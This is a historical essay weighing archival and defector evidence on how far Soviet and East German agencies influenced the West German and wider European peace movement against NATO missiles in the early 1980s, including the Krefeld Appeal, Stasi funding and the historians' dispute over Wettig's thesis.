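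The next step after Moscow's decree was to brief the allied parties, since a decree alone could not influence anyone in Bonn. In June the Secretariat prepared a meeting of their international secretaries, with the peace movement on the agenda. Two German historians, Michael Ploetz and Hans-Peter Müller, traced what followed in their 2004 book *Ferngelenkte Friedensbewegung?* ("A Remote-Controlled Peace Movement?"). Gerhard Wettig, a German specialist on Soviet foreign policy who largely shares their view, reviews their findings in *Die letzte sowjetische Offensive im Kalten Krieg*.

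After a conference of communist parties in 1969, the Soviet party drew up and published guidelines for political struggle inside Western countries, which many Western readers dismissed as ideology. Ploetz and Müller found East German documents showing that officials treated the guidelines as instructions and acted on them from 1980 to 1983. The party secretaries' meetings set the line, and the East German Peace Council, an official body that belonged to the World Peace Council, then passed it to sympathetic groups in West Germany.

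This is good evidence of intention and organised activity. Wettig's claim about the effect is more limited than the book's title might suggest. He writes that the communists never dominated the protest groups but did influence some important choices. In particular, he credits them with the rule that the groups would act only by consensus.

The consensus rule could change what a march demanded. Suppose thirty groups are planning one. All thirty oppose the Pershing II, and twenty also want to condemn the Soviet SS-20. A majority vote would put both demands on the posters, but if the groups need consensus, the other ten can block the second demand, and the march opposes only NATO's missiles even though most of the organisers wanted to condemn both sides'. Wettig thinks this is roughly what happened, and that it pushed aside the people who wanted to work with dissidents in the East.

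The explanation is plausible, but a consensus rule gives everyone a veto, including anti-communists. Many pacifist groups also preferred consensus for their own reasons. To show that communists were responsible for the rule, a historian would need records of who proposed it and who would otherwise have voted it down.

### How the Krefeld Appeal came about

The documents are most detailed on the Krefeld Appeal, the petition against NATO's missiles that left out the SS-20. Its organiser was the German Peace Union. East German party envoys and West German communists had founded the union in 1960 to attract middle-class supporters, and East Germany financed and controlled it. The preparations went as follows:

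- **Early 1980.** A delegation from the union visited the Soviet Peace Committee in Moscow. Several trips to East Germany followed.
- **Spring.** The union booked the largest hall in Krefeld's Seidenweberhaus for a forum on the danger of nuclear war.
- **July.** The East German Peace Council noted that the union would hold a series of events against NATO's missiles in the autumn.
- **13 September.** The union's board formally decided to hold the forum, under a title that already appeared on the spring booking.
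- **Shortly afterwards.** Five public figures, one of them a member of the board, published almost the same invitation in a political monthly as if it were their own spontaneous idea.
- **30 October.** The union moved its own congress from Krefeld to nearby Duisburg. The delegates finished their business there in five hours and could go straight on to the forum.
- **15 November.** About 1,000 invited guests met in Krefeld, and the appeal came out of the meeting.

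Josef Weber, a former army colonel on the union's board, managed all this. He signed the final lease as a private individual, which kept the union's name off it. The signature lists went to his office and the donations to an account in his name. Weber later received the Order of Lenin. Nehring and Ziemann criticise Wettig for suggesting elsewhere that Weber "probably had a direct line to Moscow". The award makes the suggestion more credible but does not document any instructions from Moscow.

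Most of the people Weber recruited were not communists. His two most valuable partners were Gert Bastian, a general who had just given up command of an armoured division, and Petra Kelly, one of the three leaders of the Greens. They helped the union reach environmentalists and conservative voters who would otherwise have ignored it. Time's *Disarming Threat to Stability* reported 200,000 signatures by March 1981 and 1.5 million later that year. Das Blättchen (2026), a German political magazine, gives a total of four million after three years. Outsiders apparently could not inspect the lists, so these are the organisers' own figures.

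The union clearly deceived people about who had started the appeal, but not about what they were signing, since the text was short and its demand was plain. People had the same reasons to oppose the Pershing II in 1980 whether or not Weber had rented the hall.

The organiser probably affected the petition's wording more than the feeling behind it. Weber presented the text as what everyone in the room could agree on, and a communist organiser had an obvious interest in a text that left out the SS-20. But the Social Democrats' separate Bielefeld Appeal asked for much the same thing, so West Germany would very likely have had a large petition against the missiles without the union. It might have come later or collected fewer names, and there is some chance that it would have mentioned the Soviet missiles. When Bastian and Kelly left the initiative in January 1984, Bastian still rejected the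 charge that communists had controlled it, Nehring and Ziemann report.

### Party money and missing Stasi files

The German Communist Party won only about 0.2 percent of the vote in the 1980 federal election, but subsidies from East Germany's ruling party let it keep many people working full-time on peace campaigns. According to Wettig's *Neue Literatur zur sowjetischen Deutschland-Politik während des Kalten Krieges*, East Berlin also directed the party completely.

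Much of the help came in kind. In 1974 activists close to the party had founded a Committee for Peace, Disarmament and Cooperation. A publisher in Cologne let the committee use its offices for free and employed two of the committee's leading officials as editors, which gave them a legal salary. A printing firm that belonged to East Germany's foreign-currency operation offered the committee low prices. A committee with paid staff, an office and cheap leaflets has an advantage in a coalition of volunteers. This supports what the three dissenting American intelligence chiefs wrote in 1982, that communists contributed mainly by bringing separate groups together.

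Historians know this much because the ruling party's files survived. The files of the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, are less complete. Knabe, Fricke and colleagues (1997), in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte*, explain that its foreign intelligence branch was allowed to dissolve itself after the revolution and destroyed most of its operational files on the West. About 200 other Stasi units that had also worked there destroyed papers they considered sensitive. Nobody knows how many informants the Stasi had in West Germany. Wettig cites estimates of 20,000 to 30,000, which researchers extrapolated from partial records.

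A gap this large should make everyone less confident about how much the Stasi did in the peace movement. The small number of documents doesn't show that it did little, nor does suspicion about the missing files show that it did a great deal. The surviving files usually describe what officers did, and Wettig says it is hardly possible to estimate the effect on wider politics from them.

The Greens are a partial exception, because papers on their contacts with East Berlin survived. Wettig concludes that East German influence often helped Greens who wanted untroubled cooperation with East Germany prevail over independent figures such as Kelly. He also says that the East never gained control of the West German peace groups.

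### Generals for Peace

With so few files, historians have to rely on former officers' memories, which can conflict badly. Generals for Peace was a group of retired officers from NATO countries who opposed the new missiles. It grew out of a 1981 book in which Gerhard Kade, a West German economist turned peace researcher, interviewed eight former generals and admirals from eight countries. Kade afterwards ran the group.

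Markus Wolf, who headed the Stasi's foreign branch, wrote about his connection with Kade in his memoirs, which Das Blättchen quotes. By Wolf's account, one of his departments made contact soon after the group formed and gave Kade the code name "Super". Kade said the officers had no money for travel and publications and that 100,000 marks a year would help a great deal. Wolf approved the sum, and an East German research institute paid at least part of it as a donation. The KGB was also courting Kade. Wolf believed Kade persuaded it to have a Soviet general apply to join the group.

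Wolf calls Kade a former naval officer and a historian at Hamburg, but Kade seems to have been neither. Das Blättchen, which is sympathetic to the generals, suggests that Wolf confused two men and adds that no signed undertaking by Kade to work for the Stasi is on file. But the institute employee who handled the payments disputed only the method. He told the magazine that the institute had paid against receipts for particular meetings and publications, not a fixed annual sum. Two people involved, Wolf and the employee, therefore confirm that East German money reached the group. It is unclear whether the officers knew where it came from.

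The evidence on who founded the group is much weaker. Günter Bohnsack, a lieutenant colonel in Wolf's service, told the newspaper *Die Welt* in 2004 that the idea for it came from the KGB and the Stasi. He had earlier said that the movement was his own work. Because Bohnsack had worked in disinformation, a journalist at *Der Spiegel* advised readers to treat his statements with caution.

Wolf's version, in which the Stasi became involved after the group was founded, gives the Stasi a smaller role but is not necessarily more reliable. Knabe and colleagues warn that former officers of the foreign branch tended to play down their work, and that Wolf was especially good at making it look humane. There is also some reason to doubt his dates, because Kade reportedly wrote an earlier book, *Die Bedrohungslüge* ("The Threat Lie"), for the same research institute that later paid the generals. If so,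 Kade had ties to East Berlin before the group existed.

Prosecutors considered including the generals in their espionage case against Wolf but dropped the idea. No court tried Kade or any of the officers.

If Wolf is right, the money did not turn the group into a mouthpiece. He wrote that Kade had to argue for his ideas with strong-willed men who were very hard to manipulate, though Wolf also thought he could recognise the Stasi's influence in their statements. The group's stated programme was fairly balanced. According to a 1982 *New York Times* article quoted in Das Blättchen, the officers wanted both superpowers to withdraw their troops from Europe, stop developing new nuclear weapons and promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

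The last demand, a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, would have constrained NATO more than Moscow. Moscow had already made that promise, while NATO's defence against Soviet tanks depended on being willing to use nuclear weapons first. That may be why the demand suited Moscow, but a retired general might have come to support it simply by studying what a nuclear battle would do to Germany.

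### What Czechoslovak officers claimed

*Spies and Peaceniks* (Černý and Suchý, 2020) uses declassified files to study the campaign from the perspective of Czechoslovak military intelligence, which its Soviet counterpart effectively controlled. West Germany was the main target. Czechoslovak officers considered inciting marches and roadblocks, and using peace groups to declare holiday areas nuclear-free. In June 1982 they met Soviet colleagues in Prague, who agreed that "the use of so-called 'greens'" was the right approach. However, the paper does not identify any Green who took instructions, and that same month leaders of the Greens publicly complained about communist stage-management.

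Officers in Brussels, London, Paris, Vienna, Nicosia and Caracas were responsible for only 14 texts and pamphlets between them. A pamphlet in Caracas seems unlikely to have affected a vote in Bonn.

Their boldest claims concerned Belgium. The Brussels station reported that it had influenced the Walloon Socialists, trade unions and other organisations to reject the missiles, and that it had collected 30,000 signatures on a petition in Ghent and 25,000 on another in Liège. It also said it had arranged a meeting at which the Spanish ambassador warned Prime Minister Wilfried Martens that the missiles would endanger détente. At the same meeting, it said, the Belgian government received advice to postpone its decision. The government did delay, and the officers reported that their measures were the cause.

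The petitions may well have existed, since a superior could fairly easily check numbers like these. The two totals together came to about half a percent of Belgium's population. The huge march in Brussels in October 1981 shows that Belgium had many opponents of the missiles who could have signed. The report does not show how many signatories would have signed something similar anyway.

The claim about the delay is much weaker. The Belgian government had been hesitating since December 1979, before the officers wrote their report in May 1981. A Spanish diplomat who told Martens that the missiles threatened détente was repeating an argument that many Belgians were making. Crediting the Czechoslovak station with the delay would require evidence that Martens would have decided sooner without the meeting, and the published account contains none.

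The station also claimed to have influenced Antoine Sanguinetti, a retired French vice-admiral, to hold a press conference against the missiles. Sanguinetti was one of the eight officers in Kade's book, so Prague was claiming influence over a man whose group was also receiving East German money. The report is not evidence that he knew he was dealing with an intelligence service. He had called for Europe to disengage from NATO as early as 1977, so he probably did not need persuading.

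### Why reports of success are weak evidence

An intelligence officer abroad has to justify his posting. When a protest, a speech or a postponed decision suits his government, he can usually find some contact he had with the people involved. Reporting that contact as the cause helps his career and carries little risk, because his superiors cannot know what would have happened without him. They also have little reason to remove the claim, since they have their own superiors to impress. He can also easily leave his failures out of the report.

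There is a documented case of KGB officers sending false reports on a different subject. In May 1981 Brezhnev and Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of intelligence officers that the United States was preparing a nuclear first strike. Officers in the West received orders to obtain the plan. According to notes from KGB files that Wettig summarises, most of them doubted that it existed but did not dare say so, and some invented signs of it to please their superiors. Officers willing to support a false alarm about nuclear war would presumably also exaggerate the success of a petition.

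In September 1984, Czechoslovak and Soviet intelligence officers met in Prague and discussed how to evaluate active measures. Černý and Suchý report that the main criterion was damage to the enemy. The officers also considered cost, complexity, reactions and fit with Soviet foreign policy. But the operations differed so much that officers could not easily apply the same criteria to all of them or quantify the results. Many operations, especially in the United States, produced no visible response.

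This admission deserves more weight than the claims about Belgium, because the officers gained nothing by making it. The same is true of an earlier Czechoslovak report, which conceded that the pamphlets and other actions had not stopped NATO's plan. The report claimed only that they had helped to engage the public and so made deployment harder. By 1984 the missiles were arriving, despite five years of reported successes.

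### Levchenko and Mitrokhin

Defectors can fill some of the gaps in the archives, provided that readers ask how each one knew what he reported. Major Stanislav Levchenko had worked at KGB headquarters and in front organisations in Moscow, and he was the active measures officer at the KGB's Tokyo station when he fled to the United States in late 1979. He told Barron that the trick was to make people support Soviet policy "unwittingly by convincing them they are supporting something else". His first-hand experience makes him a good source on how officers planted stories and how fronts received their orders.

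But Levchenko could not have been an eyewitness to the American freeze campaign, although Barron presented him as the main authority for an article about it. He had worked in Japan, and he left the KGB at about the time of NATO's decision, before the Krefeld forum, the freeze campaign and the great marches. Anything he said about those events was either inference from earlier practice or hearsay.

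Vasili Mitrokhin had much wider access and no part in the operations. He was responsible for organising the archive of the KGB's foreign service, and from 1972 to 1984 he secretly made notes on its files at great personal risk. He and the British historian Christopher Andrew published much of the material in 1999. Wettig reports that Mitrokhin's notes confirm what Ploetz had found in East German party documents about Soviet strategy in Western Europe. This agreement is valuable because the two sets of papers came from different countries by different routes.

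Readers of the notes still depend on Mitrokhin's choice of what to copy, and they cannot compare his versions with the originals in Moscow. If a KGB officer exaggerated his success in a 1981 report, Mitrokhin's note would repeat the exaggeration even if he copied the report faithfully.

The notes are more reliable on payments. They show that the Soviet Union kept paying the Italian Communist Party large sums after the party had publicly accepted NATO as a protector of its independence. Moscow was funding a party that openly defied it, so a payment does not always prove control. Wettig also argues that Italy stayed quiet during the missile dispute because its communists gave the protests no organisational or financial support. That overstates the case, since there was a large march in Rome in October 1981.

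### Tretyakov and nuclear winter

The most far-reaching claim by a defector is that the KGB created the theory of nuclear winter to stop the Pershing II. The theory holds that smoke from burning cities and forests would block sunlight after a nuclear war and chill much of the Earth. Sergei Tretyakov, a colonel in Russian foreign intelligence and deputy head of its New York station until he defected in 2000, makes the claim in Pete Earley's book about him, *Comrade J*. By his account, Andropov's KGB had Soviet scientists produce a false report on the climate after a nuclear war, then fed the idea to peace groups, environmentalists and the Swedish journal *Ambio*.

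Tretyakov said he had been told this. He did not claim to have written or delivered the report, so he is a second-hand source on the central point. Much of the theory's history is also public, and it fits his story poorly.

In 1982 *Ambio*, a journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, devoted an issue to the effects of nuclear war. Its editors asked Paul Crutzen, a Dutch atmospheric chemist working in West Germany, to write about the atmosphere, and he did so with John Birks, an American chemist. They set out to study damage to the ozone layer, then realised that smoke, which Crutzen had already been studying in forest fires, might matter more. They estimated how much forest would burn and how much smoke it would produce, and calculated that the smoke could cut noon sunlight at ground level by at least half, and perhaps by more than 99 percent.

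Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three American colleagues then took up the idea. They added smoke to their models of the effects of dust from volcanoes, asteroid impacts and Martian storms. In *Science* in December 1983, they reported that land temperatures could fall to between −15 and −25 °C after a large nuclear war. Soviet scientists also ran simulations that year, but they used a climate model adapted from an American one.

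For Tretyakov to be right about the origin, the KGB would have had to plant the idea with Crutzen and Birks or falsify something they relied on. Their argument relied on estimates of forests, fuel and smoke, not on a secret Soviet report, and many other scientists checked those estimates. The paper in *Science* also appeared a month after the first Pershings had reached West Germany, which was late for an operation meant to keep them out.

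The nuclear winter theory was an odd argument against the Pershing II in any case. Smoke from a city burned by a Soviet SS-20 would block just as much sunlight. If the theory was correct, large arsenals on both sides were dangerous even to the country that fired first, and cancelling the Pershings would have done little to reduce that danger.

A weaker version of the story is quite believable. Once Western scientists had published the theory, Soviet officials had good reason to publicise it, and Soviet scientists discussed it openly with American colleagues by satellite in November 1983. The KGB may also have helped to spread it. Someone in the service could then have claimed that the KGB had invented the theory rather than just promoted it, much as the Brussels station claimed that a meeting with Martens had caused a Belgian delay.

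Even proof that the KGB had paid for a pamphlet on nuclear winter would not show whether the theory is true. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, using a model that took better account of the oceans and the movement of air, found much milder cooling than the 1983 paper had. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues used a newer model and again found severe cooling that lasted for years. Scientists revised their estimates because of better physics and models, and they still disagree about how much soot from burning cities would reach the upper atmosphere.

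The source of a warning does matter when people have to take someone's word for it. If Crutzen had used measurements that only the Soviet Academy of Sciences could have made, evidence of forgery would have been a good reason to discard them and redo the calculation, but not to assume that the sky would stay clear. The truth of the theory did not settle the argument over the missiles either. Someone could accept every figure in the *Science* paper and still want NATO to keep its Pershings until the Soviet Union gave up the SS-20.

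## What the peace movements' own records show, and the historians' dispute

Party files and former officers' memories give the view of people who wanted to use the missile protests. The protesters' own pledge forms, committee papers, posters and poll answers show that many West Germans were organising against nuclear weapons before NATO's decision of December 1979, for reasons that had little to do with Moscow. These records are less clear about whether communists narrowed the protesters' demands. Three German historians argued over these questions between 2009 and 2012.

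### The case against Wettig

In a long 2009 article, Gerhard Wettig treated the Western "anti-missile movement" as the result of a campaign run from Moscow. Ziemann (2009) dismissed the article in a footnote to *A Quantum of Solace?*, a history of European peace protest. He complained that Wettig relied uncritically on books based on Stasi files and cited intelligence services without giving references, and he called the argument a political accusation.

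Nehring and Ziemann then published a full critique in two versions. In the German one, *Führen alle Wege nach Moskau?* (2011), they called Wettig's interpretation empirically baseless. In the English one, they credited him with "unrivalled empirical evidence from Soviet archives" and objected mainly to what he concluded from it. The English version is fairer, because Wettig's documents on Soviet plans are good and he had himself written that the movement "as a whole was never communist-controlled". His critics accept that communists took part, and fault Wittner for leaving the World Peace Council out of his history of the movement. The two sides disagree about how much influence communists had, short of control.

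The critics' simplest objection is about dates. In 1975 protesters occupied the site of a planned nuclear power station at Wyhl, near the French border. Most of the locals behind the protest were conservatives. The protest became national news, and some of the fear of nuclear power spread to weapons because people also worried about radiation from stored warheads. Campaigners linked the two with pictures of a mushroom cloud rising above cooling towers.

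Churches were also active early. In 1976 a Protestant group in Württemberg started a campaign called Living Without Armaments, which grew out of a world church congress in Nairobi the year before. From April 1978 it asked citizens to pledge that they were ready to live without the protection of weapons, and about 25,000 had signed by the autumn of 1983. The pastor Werner Dierlamm, whose papers Ziemann has read, founded the campaign. He had served on an anti-aircraft gun as a teenager, had seen corpses lined up on the pavements of Heilbronn after an air raid in December 1944, and had campaigned against West German rearmament in the 1950s.

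Other West German groups took their model from the Netherlands. The Dutch Interchurch Peace Council had held a "peace week" every September since 1967. After NATO's decision, the council received so many invitations from West German groups that it hired a German secretary in January 1980. Aktion Sühnezeichen, a Protestant organisation that sought to atone for German crimes, visited the council that spring and began to copy its peace week and newspaper. The following year, Aktion Sühnezeichen was one of the two official organisers of the great rally in Bonn. One of the most important West German organisers was learning its methods from Dutch Protestants at about the time Moscow was issuing its decree on mobilising the Western public.

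None of this rules out a Soviet contribution to the movement's size. Living Without Armaments collected 25,000 signatures in about five years, while the organisers of the Krefeld Appeal claimed four million in three. The comparison favours Krefeld, because signing against two types of missile is much easier than renouncing all military protection. But the gap is at least consistent with the view of American analysts in 1982 that Soviet help mainly sped up a mobilisation that had other causes.

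Nehring and Ziemann argue that East German and Soviet efforts cannot explain why West German peace campaigns kept a safe distance from communists in the 1950s and early 1960s but not in the 1980s. East Berlin and Moscow had been trying to undermine West German politics since the Federal Republic began in 1949. Because that effort was constant, the explanation for the change must lie with the West Germans. Nehring and Ziemann think that many activists wanted to break with their country's anti-communist consensus, and that working beside communists was a way of ending the Cold War at home.

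This is a good argument, but the effort was not quite constant. West Germany banned its Communist Party in 1956, and a legal successor appeared only in 1968. By 1980, campaigners who worked with communists were dealing with a small registered party with offices and paid staff, rather than the illegal organisation of 1960. NATO's decision also gave the party a far more popular cause. Some of the change that the critics attribute to activists' attitudes may therefore come from the communists' better opportunities.

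The critics also say that activists knew who the communists were. Representatives of the Greens criticised the Communist Party's role in the movement's coordinating committee, so the issue was hardly a secret. Gert Bastian, the retired general, still wanted more cooperation with communists after he left the Krefeld initiative. The objection is strong for people who openly represented the Communist Party. It is weaker for Josef Weber, who kept the German Peace Union's name off the lease for the Krefeld forum, and it fails for Stasi agents. Activists who knowingly accepted a communist ally might still not have known who paid for the leaflets.

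Their last objection is that Wettig's method reproduces the Kremlin's picture of itself, because he infers influence from Soviet officials' plans to gain it and their belief that they had it. The German version adds that Wettig had put forward much the same thesis in 1983, before any archive was open. That is a reason to check how he reads the files, but it doesn't count for much alone, because someone who guessed right in 1983 would also have found that the files confirmed his view.

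### Wettig's reply and the four questions

Wettig answered in *Der Kreml und die Friedensbewegung Anfang der achtziger Jahre* (2012). He accepted that most of the protesters held different views from the Kremlin's, but thought the decisive question was how far the movement let Moscow exploit it and so supported Soviet aims against NATO, even against its own intentions.

The two sides largely answer different questions. Wettig's archival evidence is strongest on what the Soviet Union intended and did. Nehring and Ziemann concentrate on why people protested, which is relevant to whether Soviet actions changed the movement. If several hundred thousand people had their own reasons to march, Moscow probably did not bring them out. It could still have affected what the organisers printed on the posters, which is hard to judge from evidence about the marchers' motives. Neither side tries very hard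 to show an effect on policy.

Wettig's test in the reply doesn't quite match any of the four questions about influence, because a person can serve a rival's aims without the rival doing anything. A Swabian pastor who persuaded Bonn to refuse the missiles would have served a Soviet aim even if no Soviet official had heard of him, and President Carter served one in 1978 when he declined to produce the neutron bomb. A test that counts both men as successes for Moscow is too easy to pass. Wettig does say that the movement *let itself* be exploited, which implies that Soviet officials did something and the protesters went along. But then he has to show that the Soviet action made a difference, and his critics were asking whether it did.

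The reply is quite strong as a statement of the realist warning, however, because sincere protesters can bring about one-sided restraint as easily as manipulated ones.

### What 700 groups and 2.7 percent can show

Nehring and Ziemann cite rally and survey figures to support their picture of a broad movement. Almost 700 groups and associations backed the Bonn rally of 10 October 1981, and only a minority of them had links to the Communist Party. By their count, about 300,000 people came, somewhat more than the usual figure of 250,000. In surveys, 2.7 percent of West German adults called themselves active in the peace movement, the highest share in the five West European countries surveyed. Forty-five percent considered themselves potential activists.

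The 2.7 percent who called themselves peace activists outnumbered Communist Party voters by more than ten to one, since the party had won about 0.2 percent of the vote in 1980. Even if every communist voter had been an activist, they would have made up only a small minority of activists. According to Ziemann, however, the 2.7 percent figure comes from polls in 1986, more than two years after the missiles arrived in West Germany. Those polls don't show who was doing the work in 1980 and 1981.

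The count of 700 groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because supporting a rally usually means signing a call that somebody else has written. If all 700 groups had held a veto, and each had a one percent chance of objecting to any particular demand, that demand would have had less than a one in a thousand chance of surviving. The supporters therefore cannot have settled the rally's demands by unanimous agreement. A much smaller circle must have settled them, and the number of supporting groups doesn't show who was in it.

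Opposition members of the Bundestag, the West German parliament, asked the government whether the idea for the rally had come from the Committee for Peace, Disarmament and Cooperation (KOFAZ), which was close to the Communist Party. They said that a member of KOFAZ's office had proposed a "large assembly for peace" in the autumn of 1981 during a meeting on 9 December 1980, which Bastian attended. A KOFAZ conference in Frankfurt took up the plan in February 1981, and the two church organisations that officially held the rally joined much later.

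These were leading questions from the government's opponents, and they prove nothing by themselves. An autumn rally was also a fairly obvious idea. But the sequence is plausible and does not conflict with the figure of 700 groups. A few people can choose the date and draft the call for a very large crowd, a possibility Ziemann passes over when he writes that by definition no single person could be at the centre of a campaign that brought hundreds of thousands onto the streets.

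The questions do support the critics' different point that communist involvement was public knowledge. *Beteiligung der DKP, ihrer Nebenorganisationen und von ihr beeinflußter Organisationen* (Bundesregierung, 1982), the government's reply of 19 January 1982, refers to two earlier answers from May and November 1981. Anyone in the movement who followed the news could have learned of the accusation.

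### Testing the consensus rule

Wettig's strongest claim about how Moscow changed the movement concerns the consensus rule, under which joint protests carried only the demands that every participating group accepted. In a passage from the 2009 article that Nehring and Ziemann quote at length, he says communist officials urged campaigners to put aside whatever divided them, avoid any "split" and keep to a "minimal consensus", which in practice meant opposing only NATO's missiles. Some left-wing Greens took the same line against the pacifists, and Wettig says Stasi agents in important party positions helped them. Weber and his colleagues could also apply pressure by granting or refusing money and services to protesters, who often had no organisation behind them.

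Anti-communist groups had a veto too, but the rule could still favour the communists because they had the shortest list of demands. If an anti-communist group had retaliated by blocking the demand about NATO's missiles, it would have wrecked the protest it had come to join. The rule would have had this effect even if no communist had proposed it.

Several pieces of evidence support Wettig. Baron (2003), a German historian of communist influence on the Greens, also reports that communists promoted a minimal consensus, hid their real aims behind popular demands and concentrated on covertly controlling alliances. American analysts reported in 1982 that West Berlin's communists, under Soviet pressure, tried to keep demonstrators from criticising the SS-20. According to Nehring and Ziemann, many surveys found that most West Germans held both superpowers equally responsible for the arms race, so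 an appeal like Krefeld's, which mentioned only NATO's missiles, was more one-sided than public opinion.

Wettig also says that the rule marginalised people who wanted to work with dissidents in the East. A contemporary account by Süß, *»Rapallo«, Entspannungspolitik und Friedensbewegung*, supports him on the outcome. Süß wrote that dissident writers such as Jürgen Fuchs and György Konrád usually met embarrassed silence from the West German left. People did not openly refuse solidarity, but they did little. However, Süß was describing the great majority of the left. This weakens Wettig's explanation, because if most people did not want to talk about dissidents, a small communist minority did not need a veto to keep the subject off the platform.

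The evidence from the coordinating bodies mostly goes against the strong version of the claim. Baron, who studied the files of KOFAZ and of East Germany's ruling party, believes that communists infiltrated the movement, but he concluded that the Communist Party did not manage to force its policies on it through KOFAZ. Wilfried von Bredow and Rudolf Brocke, who interviewed many of the participants for a book published in 1987, found that communist influence was undeniable but much too weak to call control.

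Von Bredow and Brocke also found an informal coalition in the coordinating committee, formed in 1982, between groups close to the Communist Party and groups close to the Social Democrats. Both sides disliked the provocative style of the "autonomous" far left. Their alliance was about how to protest, not about missiles, but it suggests an innocent reason for a short list of demands. Social Democrats wanted a large, respectable crowd, and every extra demand gives somebody a reason to stay at home, so they could have favoured a minimal consensus without communist prompting.

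Two speeches are harder for Wettig to explain. At the rally in Amsterdam on 21 November 1981, Mient Jan Faber of the Interchurch Peace Council read out a declaration by Charter 77, the Czechoslovak human rights movement, and supported it. The Robert-Havemann-Gesellschaft, an archive of the East German opposition, records that Jürgen Fuchs spoke for East Germany's independent peace movement at another mass demonstration in Bonn on 10 June 1982. If Communists could veto anything they disliked, they would surely have vetoed Fuchs, whom East Germany had imprisoned and then expelled.

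The Amsterdam speech is weaker evidence against Wettig's claim, because the Dutch churches led that coalition and his claim is mainly about West Germany. The Bonn speech is direct evidence, though Wettig could explain it in two ways. The consensus rule covered joint demands, and organisers may have let speakers say things that the official call did not. Communists may also have accepted Fuchs in exchange for keeping the SS-20 out of the text. Still, Fuchs spoke for the Eastern dissidents, whom the rule supposedly shut out, at a rally of several hundred thousand people in the West German capital.

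Nehring and Ziemann suggest a different cause for one-sided slogans. They argue that anti-Americanism, already widespread in West Germany, united protesters with separate motives: fear that the United States would fight a nuclear war in Europe, anger about spending money that could have gone to poor countries, opposition to both blocs, and a religious conviction that humanity was about to destroy itself. In a 1982 survey, 43 percent of respondents thought Reagan's policy towards the Eastern bloc was too hard-line. Statements by American officials added to the anti-Americanism. Secretary of State Alexander Haig told a Senate committee in January 1981 that there were more important things than living in peace, and West Berlin's Greens later announced a demonstration against him with the motto "There is nothing more important than peace."

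If that is right, many marchers would have directed their anger at Washington without any rule about joint demands. This explains the crowd's mood at least as well as Wettig's account does. His account is more convincing for the wording of particular appeals, since a few organisers, including communists, wrote those texts. The most likely conclusion is that communists favoured a rule that other groups also found convenient, and that it sometimes kept criticism of Soviet missiles out of joint texts. The evidence does not show that communists imposed the rule, or that it prevented a majority who wanted to name the SS-20 from doing so.

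### Campaigners who opposed both blocs

Many activists openly criticised Soviet weapons, and their treatment in the East is a further test of the idea that Moscow steered the movement. The best-known case was European Nuclear Disarmament (END), the network behind the 1980 appeal for a nuclear-free Europe. Berger and LaPorte, in *Between Scylla and Charybdis*, describe its guiding idea as "equidistance". The historian E. P. Thompson and his colleagues rejected both superpowers as models and hoped citizens would create a democratic socialist Europe outside the blocs. They would do this through "détente from below", with ordinary people, churches and unions building contacts across the Iron Curtain without waiting for governments.

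The plan ran into trouble at END's first convention, in Brussels in 1982, when Eastern European governments refused passports to the independent peace activists the organisers had invited. Their seats stayed largely empty. Berger and LaPorte think END underestimated a basic difference between the two systems when it adopted equidistance, because its method needed a public that could speak freely and only the West had one. Thompson had expected repression to continue for a time in the East. But the empty seats are good evidence for the realist's point that an appeal addressed equally to both sides can put unequal pressure on them.

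East Germany had an independent peace movement, mostly under the protection of the Protestant churches. A chronology by the Robert-Havemann-Gesellschaft lists its main steps. In November 1981 a cloth badge reading "Swords into Ploughshares" spread through the churches' annual days of peace events. On 25 January 1982 the dissident Robert Havemann and the pastor Rainer Eppelmann published the Berlin Appeal, which called for making peace without weapons and for the withdrawal of foreign troops from both German states. Police action against people wearing the badge peaked in March, and in April the church leaders said they could no longer protect them.

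END translated the appeal and raised money to advertise it in *The Times* with the names of British supporters such as Neil Kinnock and Salman Rushdie. The group hoped that publicity would protect the appeal's signatories. The Stasi considered END a major enemy, and believed that the American government was financing it and that it worked with British intelligence. Western conservatives were making the opposite accusation, that the peace movement served the Soviet Union, and both claims were probably useful to the people who reported them.

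In May 1983 Petra Kelly and other members of parliament from the West German Greens unfurled banners on East Berlin's Alexanderplatz that read "Swords into Ploughshares" and "Disarmament in East and West". Police confiscated the banners and forced the group back to West Berlin. According to Nehring and Ziemann, Erich Honecker, the East German leader, felt he had to apologise publicly for the attack on members of the Bundestag. East Germans who wore "Swords into Ploughshares" on their sleeves could not expect such an apology.

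That month three British women caused a similar scene in Moscow. Two of them, Ann Pettitt and Karmen Cutler, had organised the 1981 march to the air base at Greenham Common in England, where women then set up a peace camp to oppose the cruise missiles. People at demonstrations used to shout that they should tell it to the Russians, so they went. *From Greenham common to red square*, a study based on interviews, press reports and the women's papers, describes the visit. The official Soviet Peace Committee expected friendly guests and arranged to film the meeting for broadcast. The women brought Olga Medvedkova, a geographer in the Moscow Trust Group, the independent peace group that Sergei Batovrin had helped to found in 1982. The committee's vice-chairman called her a criminal and walked out.

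The Soviet authorities had punished the Trust Group for its independence from the start. Its members were mostly intellectuals and Jews whom the state had refused permission to emigrate. Medvedkova and her husband had lost their posts as professors, and the authorities had put Batovrin in a psychiatric hospital. When the British women left Moscow, border guards searched them and confiscated a diary. Soviet officials blocked a second visit by about thirty women that September, although most of them later got in in smaller groups. Later in the year the police arrested Medvedkova, and she went on trial for assaulting a policeman. Western campaigners protested, and Wittner thinks the publicity led to milder treatment.

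In June 1983, Prague hosted a World Assembly for Peace and Life with the support of the World Peace Council. Charter 77 wanted to take part, but the authorities kept it out. It held that a state at war with its own citizens could not be relied on to keep the peace with its neighbours, and the hosts did not want the delegates to discuss this. Some Western delegates met Charter 77 members separately, and police broke up one of the meetings.

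That December, border officials in East Berlin arrested Barbara Einhorn, a University of Sussex academic and END member who had visited an independent group called Women for Peace and was carrying some of its papers home. A Stasi informant in Britain had given her away. The Stasi interrogated her but soon released her after END campaigned on her behalf. But it imprisoned leading members of the East German group, including Bärbel Bohley and Ulrike Poppe.

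All this is difficult to reconcile with a movement controlled from abroad, since a government does not usually arrest people it controls. It fits better with a government that supported its friends in the movement and acted against its enemies. East Germany gave the Greenham Common camp a peace medal in the same year that it arrested Einhorn. The East German authorities regarded women who blocked an American base as allies and women who met Soviet dissidents as a nuisance, even though some of the women who met dissidents had started the camp.

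### Visas, invitations and official hosts

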